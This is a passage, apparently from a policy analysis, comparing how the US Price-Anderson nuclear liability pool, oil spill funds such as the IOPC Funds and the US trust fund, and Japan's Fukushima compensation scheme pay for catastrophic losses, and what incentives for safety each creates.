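Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites, so a loss of that size is a realistic comparison. In the first year the two layers could supply only about $2.8 billion, or 3% of such a loss. However, three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service assumes that the limit on contributions would apply separately to each of three damaged reactors. That would raise the total to $47.8 billion, or 53% of the loss. The owners' annual bill would also triple, to about $74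 million per reactor.

Losses on this scale are possible at American plants, although the owners' studies suggest they are very unlikely. When owners apply to renew a reactor's licence, they estimate the cost of the worst accident they can foresee. Arceneaux and colleagues collected these estimates for five plants and found off-site costs of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The pool could cover the cheapest of these accidents in full but less than a third of the most expensive.

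The formula also determines how much an owner loses when its own accident gets worse. Between $500 million and $16.3 billion, each additional billion dollars of damage costs every owner $10.5 million per reactor, and the owner of the damaged reactor pays the same rate as the others. A company with one reactor therefore pays for about 1% of the damage it causes in this range, while a company with 17 reactors pays for about 18%. Above $16.3 billion, owners pay nothing for further damage. Arceneaux and colleagues recognise that this creates moral hazard, since an operator has less financial reason to concentrate on preventing the largest releases when its liability may be the same as for a smaller one.

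### What Three Mile Island tested

The only major accident to test the Act began on 28 March 1979, when the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The insurers had money available for families by the time the governor advised pregnant women and parents of young children to leave the area. The NRC reports that adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and that families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action by local residents over economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003.

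The insurers paid about $71 million, roughly half of the first layer. Of this, $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. The NRC gives the layer's limit at the time as $140 million, while Arceneaux and colleagues give it as $160 million. They probably differ because the NRC published the increase in the limit on 6 April 1979, nine days after the accident began.

The first layer paid ordinary claims from Three Mile Island quickly and also covered 24 years of litigation. Neither that accident nor any since has exceeded the first layer, so no owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium into the second. ANI's payments and expenses for all 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, including Three Mile Island, came to $522 million, only slightly more than the first layer now provides for a single site.

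Nobody knows how readily companies would pay for a competitor's accident, or how well a court would divide the money if there were not enough for every victim. Once claims seem likely to exceed the liability limit, insurers and owners can pay out only 15% of that limit without the court's approval. The court must set priorities among the claimants and hold back money for injuries that have not yet appeared. This protects people who fall ill later but would delay payment to people who had already lost their homes.

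### Whether the owners could pay

Each year, owners must give the NRC evidence that they could pay their contributions. According to the eCFR, this can be a bond, a letter of credit, a deposit of government securities, or certified accounts showing that they could produce the cash within three months. Most submit accounts of their cash flow, which is the cheapest method but gives the weakest assurance, because last year's accounts cannot show how much cash a company would have after a disaster.

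If an owner fails to pay, ANI will advance up to $30 million for one accident, or $60 million for more than one, and recover it later with interest. The $30 million limit is little more than one reactor's maximum contribution for a year. The NRC can then pay the missing premium itself, which gives the government a claim on all of the owner's property. If the NRC decides that the owner can afford to repay it but the owner has not done so within 120 days of receiving notice, the NRC will move to suspend the owner's licence for 30 days and can later revoke it. The threat of losing its licence gives a company that can pay a strong reason to do so, but it does not help the NRC collect from a company that has no money, and taxpayers would lose whatever the NRC could not recover.

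Arceneaux and colleagues tested how large a bill the owners could bear, using a method that the finance professor Ronald Melicher had devised for the NRC in 1976. They took the 2018 accounts of eight companies and subtracted annual charges of $5 million to $150 million per reactor. They then looked at the effect on earnings per share, return on shareholders' equity, cash flow and interest coverage, which they calculated as

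interest coverage = (net income + interest expense) / interest expense

The study treated a ratio below 2 as a sign of hardship. Exelon, which then owned the equivalent of 17.35 reactors, had a ratio of 2.36, which would have fallen to 2.15 with a charge of $20 million per reactor and to 1.83 with one of $50 million. The study concluded that the most that seven of the eight companies could afford in a year was between $20 million and $50 million per reactor. The present limit of $24.7 million is near the bottom of this range, but the $74 million that owners would owe after three simultaneous accidents is well above it.

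Even the more modest conclusion is open to doubt. One of the eight companies, Pacific Gas and Electric, filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, and a subsidiary of another, FirstEnergy, had done so in March 2018, although neither had to pay for a nuclear accident. Two companies already had ratios below 2 before the study subtracted any charge. The method also tests a single year, while collecting the maximum contribution would take about seven. Arceneaux and colleagues acknowledge that a company might manage three annual payments but not a fourth.

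A severe accident might also make the other owners poorer just when their payments were due. Of the 31 boiling-water reactors operating in the United States in 2021, 19 had the same reactor and containment designs as the damaged units at Fukushima. If an accident revealed a flaw in a common design, the NRC might close all the reactors that shared it, and their owners would lose the electricity sales from those reactors while they were paying for the accident.

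Collecting the money beforehand would remove this danger and most of the delay, but it would be expensive. If each owner had to set aside $158 million per reactor that could have earned 5% more elsewhere, the fund would cost the owner $7.9 million per reactor a year. By comparison, the average premium for the first layer in 2025 was about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor.

### What the cap is worth

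Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because it lets the industry avoid paying for the worst accidents and so makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that victims can count on the pool's money and might get less, or wait longer, through ordinary lawsuits. Senator James McClure also pointed out in 1985 that the government had "never paid out 1 dime" in public liability claims. But free insurance is valuable even to someone who never makes a claim. A family that received free fire insurance for 30 years would save 30 years of premiums, whether or not its house burned down. Here, the potential victims provide the free insurance, or taxpayers do if Congress decides to compensate the victims.

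The size of the subsidy is much harder to estimate. The most expensive accident modelled in the licence studies, at Fermi 2 in Michigan, had an estimated cost of $56.8 billion and a probability of 7.2 in a million per year. The industry's liability was then limited to $13.4 billion, so $43.4 billion of the loss would have had no cover. Multiplying that amount by the probability gives an expected uncovered loss of about $312,000 a year. If the accident were ten times as likely as the owner estimated, the figure would be $3.1 million. Other accidents that exceed the limit would add to the total.

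An insurer would charge more than the expected loss, because it would need capital to pay a claim of $43 billion. At the rate ANI charges for the first layer, $1.1 million for each $500 million of cover, the premium for Fermi 2 would be about $95 million a year. That is certainly too high, since the first layer pays for small accidents, which are far more common than enormous ones. The true value of the cap could still be anywhere in a very wide range. At $312,000 it would hardly affect the cost of running a reactor, but at tens of millions of dollars a year it might determine whether a company built one.

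The size of the subsidy also depends on what would happen without the Act. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a company's assets already limit its liability, so combining compulsory insurance with a liability cap well above what the company could pay improves on unlimited liability. This is persuasive for a company like Evergy, which had about $10 billion of shareholders' equity in 2018 and could never have paid $16 billion, but less so for Duke Energy, which had $44 billion. The argument is also stronger for compensation than for deterrence, because victims receive more from the pool than from a bankrupt operator, but the operator pays only a small part of that money.

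An ANI representative defended the cap at a Senate hearing in 2002 by suggesting that very few utilities would accept joint responsibility without one. A company in New York, for example, would have to pay for an accident in California. An unlimited promise could ruin a careful company because of a distant competitor's mistake, which is a good reason to limit what the other owners contribute. But it does not explain why the law should also limit what the operator responsible for the accident owes. Congress could keep the cap on retrospective premiums and leave that operator liable for the rest, up to everything it owned.

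Utilities and equipment suppliers have told Congress since 1957 that nobody would build reactors on those terms. They may have been right, especially in the early years, but they also stood to gain if Congress believed them.

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted the $560 million cap and held without dissent that limiting liability did not violate equal protection. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the cap was rationally related to Congress's aim of encouraging private companies to build and operate nuclear plants. A law can easily pass this test even if another law would have been fairer or made reactors safer, so the decision left Congress to judge whether a cap was good policy.

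### The same charge for every large reactor

ANI's premiums for the first layer vary from site to site, but every large reactor owes the same retrospective premium, even though the licence studies suggest that risk differs widely between reactors. At Nine Mile Point 1, in a rural part of New York State, the worst accident would cost $6.05 billion and has an estimated probability of 3.1 in a million per year, so the expected harm is about $19,000 a year. For Fermi 2, in an urban area, the expected harm is about $409,000 a year, or 22 times as much. These estimates come from the reactors' owners and cover only the worst accident at each reactor, so the true ratio could be quite different, though the two reactors are very unlikely to be equally dangerous.

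Equal shares are hard to dispute, which could speed up payment after an accident, but they give an owner almost no reason to reduce its own risk. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $6 billion accident, the expected bill for the second layer is $55,000 a year. Halving the risk would save the pool $27,500 a year, but the owner's share of that saving would be only about $290.

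A separate criticism concerns the rules for small reactors, which let the owner of a plant with several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts count them as one if their total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, the owner of a plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere, instead of $995.6 million. This is reasonable if the danger depends on the plant's total size, since the owner of a single large reactor with the same capacity would owe the same amount.

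Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in all. Its owner would need only one insurance policy of at most $74 million, and would owe nothing when another plant had an accident. For these reactors, the government still pays for damage above the required insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

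The amount of insurance a small reactor needs comes from a formula in a regulation that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued in 1960:

required cover = $185 × thermal power in kilowatts × population factor

The population factor ranges from 1 to 2, depending on how many people live nearby, and the required cover must be between $4.5 million and $74 million. A reactor with 250,000 kilowatts of thermal power would need about $46 million of cover in a remote area. Near a large population, the formula would give $92.5 million, so the $74 million limit would apply. The NRC amended this regulation in March 2026, but the eCFR showed the same limits in August.

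Small reactors contain less radioactive material, so their owners can reasonably contribute less. The sudden change at 100 megawatts is harder to justify. The owner of a single 99-megawatt reactor contributes nothing to the second layer, while the owner of a 101-megawatt reactor owes as much as if the reactor were ten times the size. Doane (2021), then the NRC's executive director for operations, acknowledged in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress* that a plant with several small reactors might need far less cover than a large reactor with a similar output. Having less cover could be a problem if one event damaged several reactors at once. Doane thought it sensible to examine whether the rules were unfair and said the NRC could correct them without new legislation.

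The exemption could also shrink the pool. If a company replaces a large reactor with a plant like NuScale's, the second layer loses up to $165.9 million. The number of operating reactors has already fallen from 110 in 1996 to 94, and after adjusting for inflation, the cover available for one accident was lower in 2020 than in 1988.

### Whether the pool makes operators police one another

When one owner's precautions save the pool money, nearly all of the saving goes to the other owners, as with ANI's refunds. An inspector who works for all the owners could act on their shared interest in such savings.

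The industry has such an inspector, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants, and collects and shares good practices. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), whose title refers to the fact that an accident at any one company would hurt them all. Trout draws on Rees's findings that INPO was very effective and had considerable power. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the company's board and to the NRC. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

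Insurance gives INPO some of this power. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for cleaning up the plant itself, which the Price-Anderson Act does not cover. The minimum is now $1.06 billion per site, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own, provides it. NEIL requires its members to join INPO, so a utility that left INPO would risk losing the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

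This insurance probably gives the utilities a stronger reason to inspect one another than the retrospective premium does. An accident can destroy a reactor but release too little radiation for claims to exhaust the first layer, and NEIL's members would share the insured part of that loss. At Three Mile Island, the clean-up cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times what the liability insurers paid. NEIL also reinsures part of the first layer (27% of ANI's liability risk in 2019), so its members share some of the cost of smaller claims.

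The effect of retrospective premiums is hard to separate from everything else that changed, but the timing suggests they were not the main cause. Congress created the second layer in 1975, but the industry did not found INPO until after the 1979 accident, when an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. Congress raised the maximum to $63 million only in 1988.

If each of the 95 reactors had a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $6 billion accident every year, the industry's expected bill for the second layer would be only $5.2 million a year. Owners would save little by reducing that bill, but they have much more to lose if an accident elsewhere leads the NRC or frightened voters to close their reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour brings in about $315 million in revenue a year. Losing one year of that revenue would cost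 the owner about twice as much as the maximum retrospective premium, which the owner would have seven years to pay.

Trout, who is generally optimistic about insurers as regulators, also attributes INPO's success to peer pressure, the constant threat of government action and a form of shared liability, by which he means the public's fragile trust in nuclear power. INPO's warnings carry more weight because it can pass them on to the NRC, which inspects the same plants and can shut them down. Utilities would therefore have good reason to monitor each other's safety even if Congress abolished the retrospective premium.

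## Oil spill funds financed by levies on oil

Oil companies have paid for one another's spills many times, whereas no American reactor owner has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The United States has taxed each barrel of oil and saved the money for future spills. More than 120 other countries belong to an international scheme that mostly bills companies that receive oil by sea only when claims are expected. Under both arrangements the shipowner pays first, up to a limit, and money from the oil trade covers some or all of the rest.

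### A tax collected before any spill

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. Congress had created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund three years earlier, but the tax that finances it began only in January 1990, at 5 cents a barrel. Later that year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which set out who must pay for a spill.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), the company responsible for a spill must pay for the clean-up, damage to natural resources and certain economic losses, such as lost earnings. Liability is strict, and the only defences are an act of God, an act of war and the conduct of certain third parties. Liability is also capped, but the cap does not apply if the company caused the spill through gross negligence or by breaking a federal safety rule.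 Owners of larger ships must prove in advance that they could pay up to their limit, usually with a guarantee from an insurer.

Suppose a tanker owner's liability is limited to $150 million and the tanker's spill costs $2 billion. The Coast Guard, which runs the fund, can start the clean-up with the fund's money instead of waiting for the owner to accept responsibility. Fishermen and hotel owners send their claims to the shipowner, and if it doesn't settle within 90 days, they can turn to the fund. The owner pays $150 million in all and can ask the fund to refund anything it has paid above that. The fund can spend up to $1.5 billion on one incident, including at most $750 million for natural resources. Neither the owner nor the fund covers the remaining $350 million. If the owner was grossly negligent, the limit no longer applies and the government can sue it for what the fund spent, but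 an owner whose only asset was the ship could repay very little.

Congress has let the tax lapse several times. Nobody paid it between 1995 and 2006 or in 2019, and it was 9 cents a barrel when it expired again on 31 December 2025. The IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026) confirmed that no oil spill tax would apply in 2026 unless Congress changed the law. *Trump and Congress Just Gifted Big Oil a Multimillion Dollar Stocking Stuffer*, a commentary by the environmental group PEER, criticised the lapse, which cost the fund about $500 million a year.

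The fund does not need that money soon. Its balance grew from $485 million in 2006 to $9.6 billion in 2024. It earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than the government had recently been spending from it. As with the FDIC's full fund, Congress can reasonably stop collecting the levy if its only purpose is to keep money ready, but not if its purpose is to charge for the risk each barrel creates.

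The tax never covered all the oil that could spill. In 2011 the IRS decided that crude from oil sands did not count as crude oil for tax purposes, although the fund would still pay to clean it up. An importer could therefore avoid the tax by switching to oil-sands crude, without reducing the risk.

### Deepwater Horizon

In 2010 the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and the well beneath it released more than 100 million gallons of oil. The law then required an offshore operator to pay the full cost of the clean-up but capped its liability for damages at $75 million. The fund could spend at most $1 billion on one incident. BP, which operated the well, waived its liability cap. The Congressional Research Service puts the payments by BP and the other responsible companies at about $67 billion in 2018 dollars.

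The companies paid these costs directly, so the costs did not count towards the fund's limit. The fund gains from the disaster in the long run, because a settlement over civil penalties pays it $76 million a year until 2031.

The outcome depended on how rich the operator was. If the operator had been worth $5 billion, it and the fund could together have paid $6 billion, or 9% of the bill. Even if Congress now let the fund spend its whole $9.6 billion on a single spill, such an operator and the fund could pay only about 22% of a bill that size. BP was rich enough for ordinary liability to work much as it does in Shavell's model, once the company had waived a statutory limit that would have removed most of its liability for damages.

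### A tax for abandoned waste sites

American oil companies pay another tax on each barrel for Superfund, the federal programme that has cleaned up hazardous waste sites since 1980. The Environmental Protection Agency makes polluters pay when it can. Taxes on oil and chemicals help to pay for sites whose polluters have dissolved, have no money or cannot be identified. The oil tax lapsed at the end of 1995 and returned in 2023. The rate for 2026 is 18 cents a barrel, twice the old oil spill rate, and KPMG's *“Oil spill tax” imposed under section 4611 expired on December 31, 2025* (2026) notes that the Superfund tax has no expiry date.

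The oil spill tax paid for accidents that might still happen, while much of the waste at Superfund sites had been in the ground for decades. A refinery that opened in 2020 may be paying Superfund tax to clean up a dump that closed in 1970. The tax cannot deter dumping that has already happened, and McCarthy's argument that people owe compensation for the risks they impose does not apply to a company that did not exist at the time. The connection between the refinery and the waste is even weaker because the Superfund law generally excludes crude oil and fuels from its definition of hazardous substances.

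The best argument for the tax is that somebody has to pay to clean up the sites, and the oil industry has a closer connection to the waste than the average taxpayer does, because oil is the raw material for many of the chemicals found there. This argument is about who should pay for past pollution, so it would be just as strong if the industry had since become perfectly safe.

### Billing oil companies after a spill

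The international scheme was a response to the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall in 1967. Governments disagreed about whether to charge the ship or its cargo for such a disaster, and eventually charged both. A 1969 treaty made shipowners strictly liable up to a limit, and a 1971 treaty created a fund for damage above it. In 1992, governments replaced both treaties with versions that provide more money.

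The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) run the scheme from London. The treaties' limits are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on a basket of currencies and worth about $1.37.

| Layer | Who pays | Total available, including the layers above |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner | The owner or its insurer | SDR 4.51 million for the smallest tankers to SDR 89.77 million for the largest ($6 million to $123 million) |
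| 1992 Fund | Oil receivers in 123 member states | SDR 203 million ($279 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in the 34 states that have joined it | SDR 750 million (about $1 billion) |

A company must contribute if it receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year. A paper on contributions by the IOPC Funds (2025) sets out the calculation:

levy per tonne = amount the fund needs / tonnes that all contributors received

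A general account covers running costs and the first SDR 4 million of each spill. For a more expensive spill, the organisation opens a separate account and bills companies for the oil they received in the year before the spill. After the tanker *Marine Honour* spilled fuel oil at Singapore in June 2024, the organisation billed everyone who had received enough oil in 2023 to owe a levy. One levy of £15 million, due in March 2026, came to 1.04 pence a tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes in 2023 therefore owed about £104,000, even if none of its oil had passed through Singapore.

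This works like a retrospective premium, and a company cannot reduce it by importing less after the spill. The levies due in March 2026 totalled £34.5 million, or about 2.4 pence a tonne. The American tax of 9 cents a barrel was about 66 cents a tonne, roughly 20 times as much. The American fund was building up a large reserve, while the international fund collects little more than it expects to need soon, which makes its levies harder to predict. In 2004 the levy for the *Prestige*, a tanker that had sunk off Spain, was 5.5 pence a tonne on its own.

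The fund relies on governments to report which companies received oil. According to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), companies have paid 98% of the contributions based on the reports received, but 30 member states had reports outstanding at the end of 2025. The Dominican Republic's missing reports went back to 1999. The organisation can now bill companies based on its own estimates. It also withholds payment from a government if its reports or its companies' contributions are at least two years late, but it still pays private victims in that country.

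### Why the cargo pays as well as the ship

A tanker spill requires both a ship and a cargo of oil, so the shipowner and the oil receivers would each pay for the entire loss under marginal charges, or half of it under the Shapley value. The treaties instead charge the shipowner for the first part of the loss and the receivers for the next. If a small ship causes a large spill, the receivers pay almost the whole bill.

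There are also practical reasons to charge oil receivers. A tanker may be its owner's only asset, whereas oil receivers are often large companies with refineries on land, which makes them easy to find and usually able to pay. The treaties also channel liability to the shipowner, so victims generally cannot sue the company that hired the ship. Without the levy, oil companies that hire tankers would usually pay nothing towards the damage.

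Keating's case for charging an activity as a whole fits this arrangement well, since the oil trade includes buyers as much as carriers. However, the companies that pay may have nothing to do with the risk in a particular place. Indian companies received 17% of the oil that counted towards contributions in 2024. Companies in Oman and 37 other territories received none, but the fund also covers those territories' coasts.

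### The *Terranova* and its insurer

The small tanker *Terranova* capsized and sank in Manila Bay on 25 July 2024. The treaty limits the owner's liability to SDR 4.51 million, or about $6 million, but the owner's insurer, Steamship Mutual, submitted claims of $12.6 million for responding to the spill and removing oil. The 1992 Fund covers valid claims above the owner's limit.

Under a 2006 voluntary agreement, owners of small tankers and their insurers reimburse the fund until their total payments for a spill reach SDR 20 million ($27 million). This shifts part of the cost from oil receivers back to shipowners and their insurers. The IOPC Funds expect the total for the *Terranova* spill to exceed that amount, in which case oil receivers around the world will pay the excess.

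By the end of 2025 the fund and the insurer had collected 41,516 claims through their joint offices. The fund had paid 17 million pesos, about $290,000. It planned to start distributing compensation in one of the affected provinces early in 2026, about 18 months after the spill. Experts had first studied how the oil affected fisheries and how the market changed afterwards. Victims of an earlier Philippine spill, from the *Princess Empress* in February 2023, had made 40,842 claims, and payments had been made on 36,873 of them by the end of 2025.

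Steamship Mutual is a protection and indemnity club, a mutual insurer that shipowners own. Afroze (2026), in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, dates the first such club to 1855, when ordinary marine insurers did not want to cover claims by injured crew and other third parties. Twelve clubs now insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million and buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1 billion. They have also promised one another further contributions after a larger loss, which would raise the total to about $9 billion.

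Unlike the oil funds, a club can charge a careless shipowner more than a careful one or refuse to insure it. Refusal is a serious threat because a tanker needs this insurance to dock at nearly all the world's major oil terminals, according to CSIS. When the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for ships carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports fell sharply.

Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in maritime safety and proposes them as a model for AI, but does not measure their effect on safety. The limits on liability give a club less reason to prevent the worst accidents, as they do for the nuclear insurers.

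### Partial payment after the *Erika* and the *Prestige*

If valid claims exceed the limit, each claimant receives the same proportion:

share of each claim paid = M / C

M is the most that the shipowner and the fund can pay, and C is the total of all valid claims. Nobody knows C soon after a spill. If the fund paid the first claimants in full, it might have nothing left for the last, so it starts by paying a low proportion of each claim and raises the proportion if C is smaller than it allowed for.

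The *Erika* broke apart off Brittany in December 1999. The fund began by paying 50% of each accepted claim in 2000 and reached 100% only in 2003, which would have been too late for a business that needed money to survive the summer of 2000. It could pay in full partly because the French government and the oil company Total had agreed to be paid after the other claimants. The fund collected £118 million for the spill and returned £51.2 million to contributors in 2012 and 2014.

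The *Prestige* lost 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil in 2002, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*. The shipowner and the fund together owed at most €171.5 million under the treaties, so the fund at first paid only 15% of each claim. In 2018 the Spanish Supreme Court put the losses at €1,439 million, including €885 million of pollution damage (IOPC Funds, 2023). The treaty maximum would cover 12% of the total, or 19% of the pollution damage.

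The court also ruled that the shipowner could not limit its liability and that its insurer, the London P&I Club, was liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion. This was far more than the treaties provided, but the Club resisted the claim in the English courts. The fund tried to recover money from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had certified the ship's condition. It sued ABS on 30 October 2012, two weeks before a ten-year time limit in French law expired, and the fund's members were still discussing the case in November 2025, according to a draft record by the IOPC Funds (2025).

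After these two spills, governments created the Supplementary Fund in 2003. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, the fund's limit would have been about €950 million, enough to cover all the pollution damage the court found. No spill has yet needed the fund, and most members of the 1992 Fund have not joined it.

### Ships without owners or insurers

In February 2024 the barge *Gulfstream* capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. It had no insurance, and investigators still do not know who owned it. In May 2024 Angolan authorities detained the tug *Solo Creed* in connection with other offences, but it escaped in November and had not been found by the end of 2025. No lawsuit could have produced money quickly. The IOPC Funds had nevertheless paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars ($6.5 million) by the end of 2025, out of claims for $48.5 million.

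The fund also pays when an insurer refuses. After the *Nesa R3* sank off Oman in 2013, its insurer would not consider any claims because the cargo had come from Iran. Four months later the fund's members authorised payments to victims and told its director to seek the money from the owner and the insurer (IOPC Funds, 2025).

Another spill off Oman has exposed a gap in this protection. The *Caroline Bezengi*, carrying an estimated 800,000 barrels of Russian oil, ran aground there on 30 June 2026, three weeks after an apparent explosion on board. No recognised Western insurer covered it. *Oil Spill From Grounded Shadow Fleet Tanker Could Rival Exxon Valdez* (2026), a Reuters report on gCaptain, quotes the IOPC Funds as saying they would not pay for the clean-up because the incident was being treated as an "act of war", which the treaties exclude.

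Nobody had claimed responsibility for an attack. *Nobody's Oil* (Karat, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that the IOPC Funds have published no reasoned decision and that Oman is paying for the response on its shore. Estimates of the cost range from $200 million to $500 million. If the fund had accepted the claims, its $279 million limit would have covered the lowest estimate in full and 56% of the highest.

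There may be more cases like this. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) cites an estimate that about 1,000 tankers, which would be 15% to 20% of the world's total, belong to the shadow fleet of ships that hide their identity to evade sanctions and insurance bans. *Shipping's two-tier system is now a structural risk, nations warn* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that shipping nations now regard uninsured shadow fleets as a permanent feature of the industry. The threat of losing insurance cannot force a shipowner to comply if it already operates without insurance and has found ports willing to receive its oil.

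### What a flat charge rewards

The IOPC Funds have a good record on compensation. Since 1978 they have dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid out £823 million, some of it to victims of spills from ships with no insurer or no known owner. Payment can be slow, and some victims get little or nothing because compensation is capped and spills caused by war are excluded. Few of these victims would have recovered more by suing a company whose only ship had sunk.

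The levies do much less for safety. Oil receivers pay them, so a carrier that trains its crew well saves nothing on the levy. A receiver saves very little by choosing a better carrier, because nearly all the saving goes to the other contributors, as it does among reactor owners. French courts gave Total a stronger reason for care when they convicted it over its vetting of the *Erika*, a judgment France's highest court upheld in 2012.

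Large tanker spills have become much rarer since the 1970s, but the levies probably did not cause the decline. Over the same period, governments required double hulls and inspected more ships in port, and these measures apply directly to the ships that might spill oil.

A fund could charge more for oil that arrived in a ship with a poor inspection record. But at the international rates for 2026, the levy on a cargo of 100,000 tonnes was only about £2,400. Charging ten times as much for a dangerous ship would add less than £22,000 to a voyage that might cost more than $1 million. The old American tax was larger, at about $66,000 on the same cargo. Halving it for safe ships and doubling it for dangerous ones would have made a difference of almost $100,000 per cargo, enough to matter to an importer choosing between two similar tankers.

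## Who pays when the pool runs out

Oman never promised to insure the *Caroline Bezengi*, but it paid for the response on its own shore when the IOPC Funds refused to. Governments are often in this position. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly commit to leaving disaster victims without help or letting a critical industry collapse, so it carries the risk whether or not it has agreed to. If a minister announced in advance that the government would rescue nobody, most people could predict that the minister would give in after a disaster rather than leave voters without homes. Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors got a government rescue in 2023.

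An implicit guarantee of this kind costs the industry nothing and can weaken its incentive to take care. The firm in the earlier example has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and it could halve that chance by spending $200 million. If the government pays the victims but lets the firm fail, the precaution still saves the owners only $50 million in expected losses. If the government also rescues the firm and the owners keep half of what they had, the saving falls to $25 million. Lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to check how safe the firm is.

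With an explicit backstop, the government can charge for its promise. Before any loss, it could collect a fee equal to the expected harm above the firm's assets, which is $900 million without the precaution and $450 million with it. Taking the precaution would then save the firm $500 million in fees and expected liability, which is enough. The government could instead pay first and recover the money from the industry later. It would then know exactly how much to collect without estimating a probability. But the firm that caused the loss might have nothing left, and its competitors or their customers would then have to pay.

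### Unlimited liability at Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese law made the operator alone strictly liable for all the damage, with no equivalent of the American cap, but required it to have only ¥120 billion of cover for each site. Private insurers would not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the government did under a separate contract. The law also required the government to help an operator whose liability exceeded its cover if the government thought help was necessary, but did not specify how much.

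TEPCO had paid about ¥11.74 trillion (about $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar) by 31 July 2026, including decontamination costs, according to its *福島復興本社における賠償・環境再生・復興推進等に関する取り組み状況* (2026). The government's contracts for Fukushima Daiichi and a neighbouring plant had provided ¥188.9 billion, or 1.6% of that total.

Unlimited liability could not produce the other 98%. Bankruptcy would have left the victims worse off, because the law gave a power company's bondholders priority over them. In 2011 the government therefore set up a compensation body, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives the NDF bonds, which the NDF cashes when TEPCO needs money. The NDF passes the money to TEPCO as a grant, and TEPCO pays the victims. Nuclear operators, including TEPCO, then make yearly contributions to the NDF, which uses them to repay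 the government.

TEPCO's April 2026 notice, *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation*, puts the earlier grants at ¥11.48 trillion. Grants and the government's indemnity have therefore paid for nearly all the compensation so far. TEPCO announced another grant on 25 November 2026.

The arrangement has paid victims more than any pool described so far could. TEPCO's *原子力損害賠償のお支払い状況等* (2026) breaks down the payments to the end of May. Individuals had received about ¥3.56 trillion, not counting ¥449 billion for losses connected with voluntary evacuation. Businesses and other organisations had received ¥7.53 trillion, including payments for decontamination. The company also said it would not reject claims merely because the legal time limit had passed. It is still paying roughly ¥12 billion a month, judging by the increase since TEPCO's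 *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025).

TEPCO's creditors also fared much better under the arrangement than they would have in a bankruptcy. Bondholders received full payment. Shareholders kept their shares, but these lost most of their value, and in 2012 the NDF bought a majority of the voting rights for ¥1 trillion. In 2022 a court ordered four former executives to pay ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the accident, far more than they could pay. The Tokyo High Court overturned the order in 2025, concluding that they could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

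### Customers, taxpayers and the other operators

In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at ¥21.5 trillion. That was still the official estimate in 2021, when Lee reported on the spending in *Japan Invests 138 Trillion Won So Far in Handling Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. The government divided the cost as follows.

| Cost | Amount | Who was to pay |
|---|---|---|
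| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8.0 trillion | TEPCO |
| Compensation | ¥7.9 trillion | TEPCO (¥3.9 trillion), other large power companies (¥3.7 trillion) and newer electricity retailers (¥0.24 trillion) |
| Decontamination | ¥4.0 trillion | The NDF, from its profit on TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | ¥1.6 trillion | Taxpayers |

Under this plan, taxpayers would bear about 7% of the cost and other electricity companies about 18%. The true share for taxpayers is probably higher, because they also pay the interest on the government's borrowing until the NDF repays it. At an interest rate of 1%, that comes to ¥10 billion a year for each trillion yen borrowed. Shares that cost ¥1 trillion would also have to sell for about ¥5 trillion to produce the planned profit. If they sell for less, TEPCO or taxpayers will have to cover the difference. In 2023 the government raised its estimate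 of the total cost to ¥23.4 trillion, including ¥2.2 trillion for storing soil.

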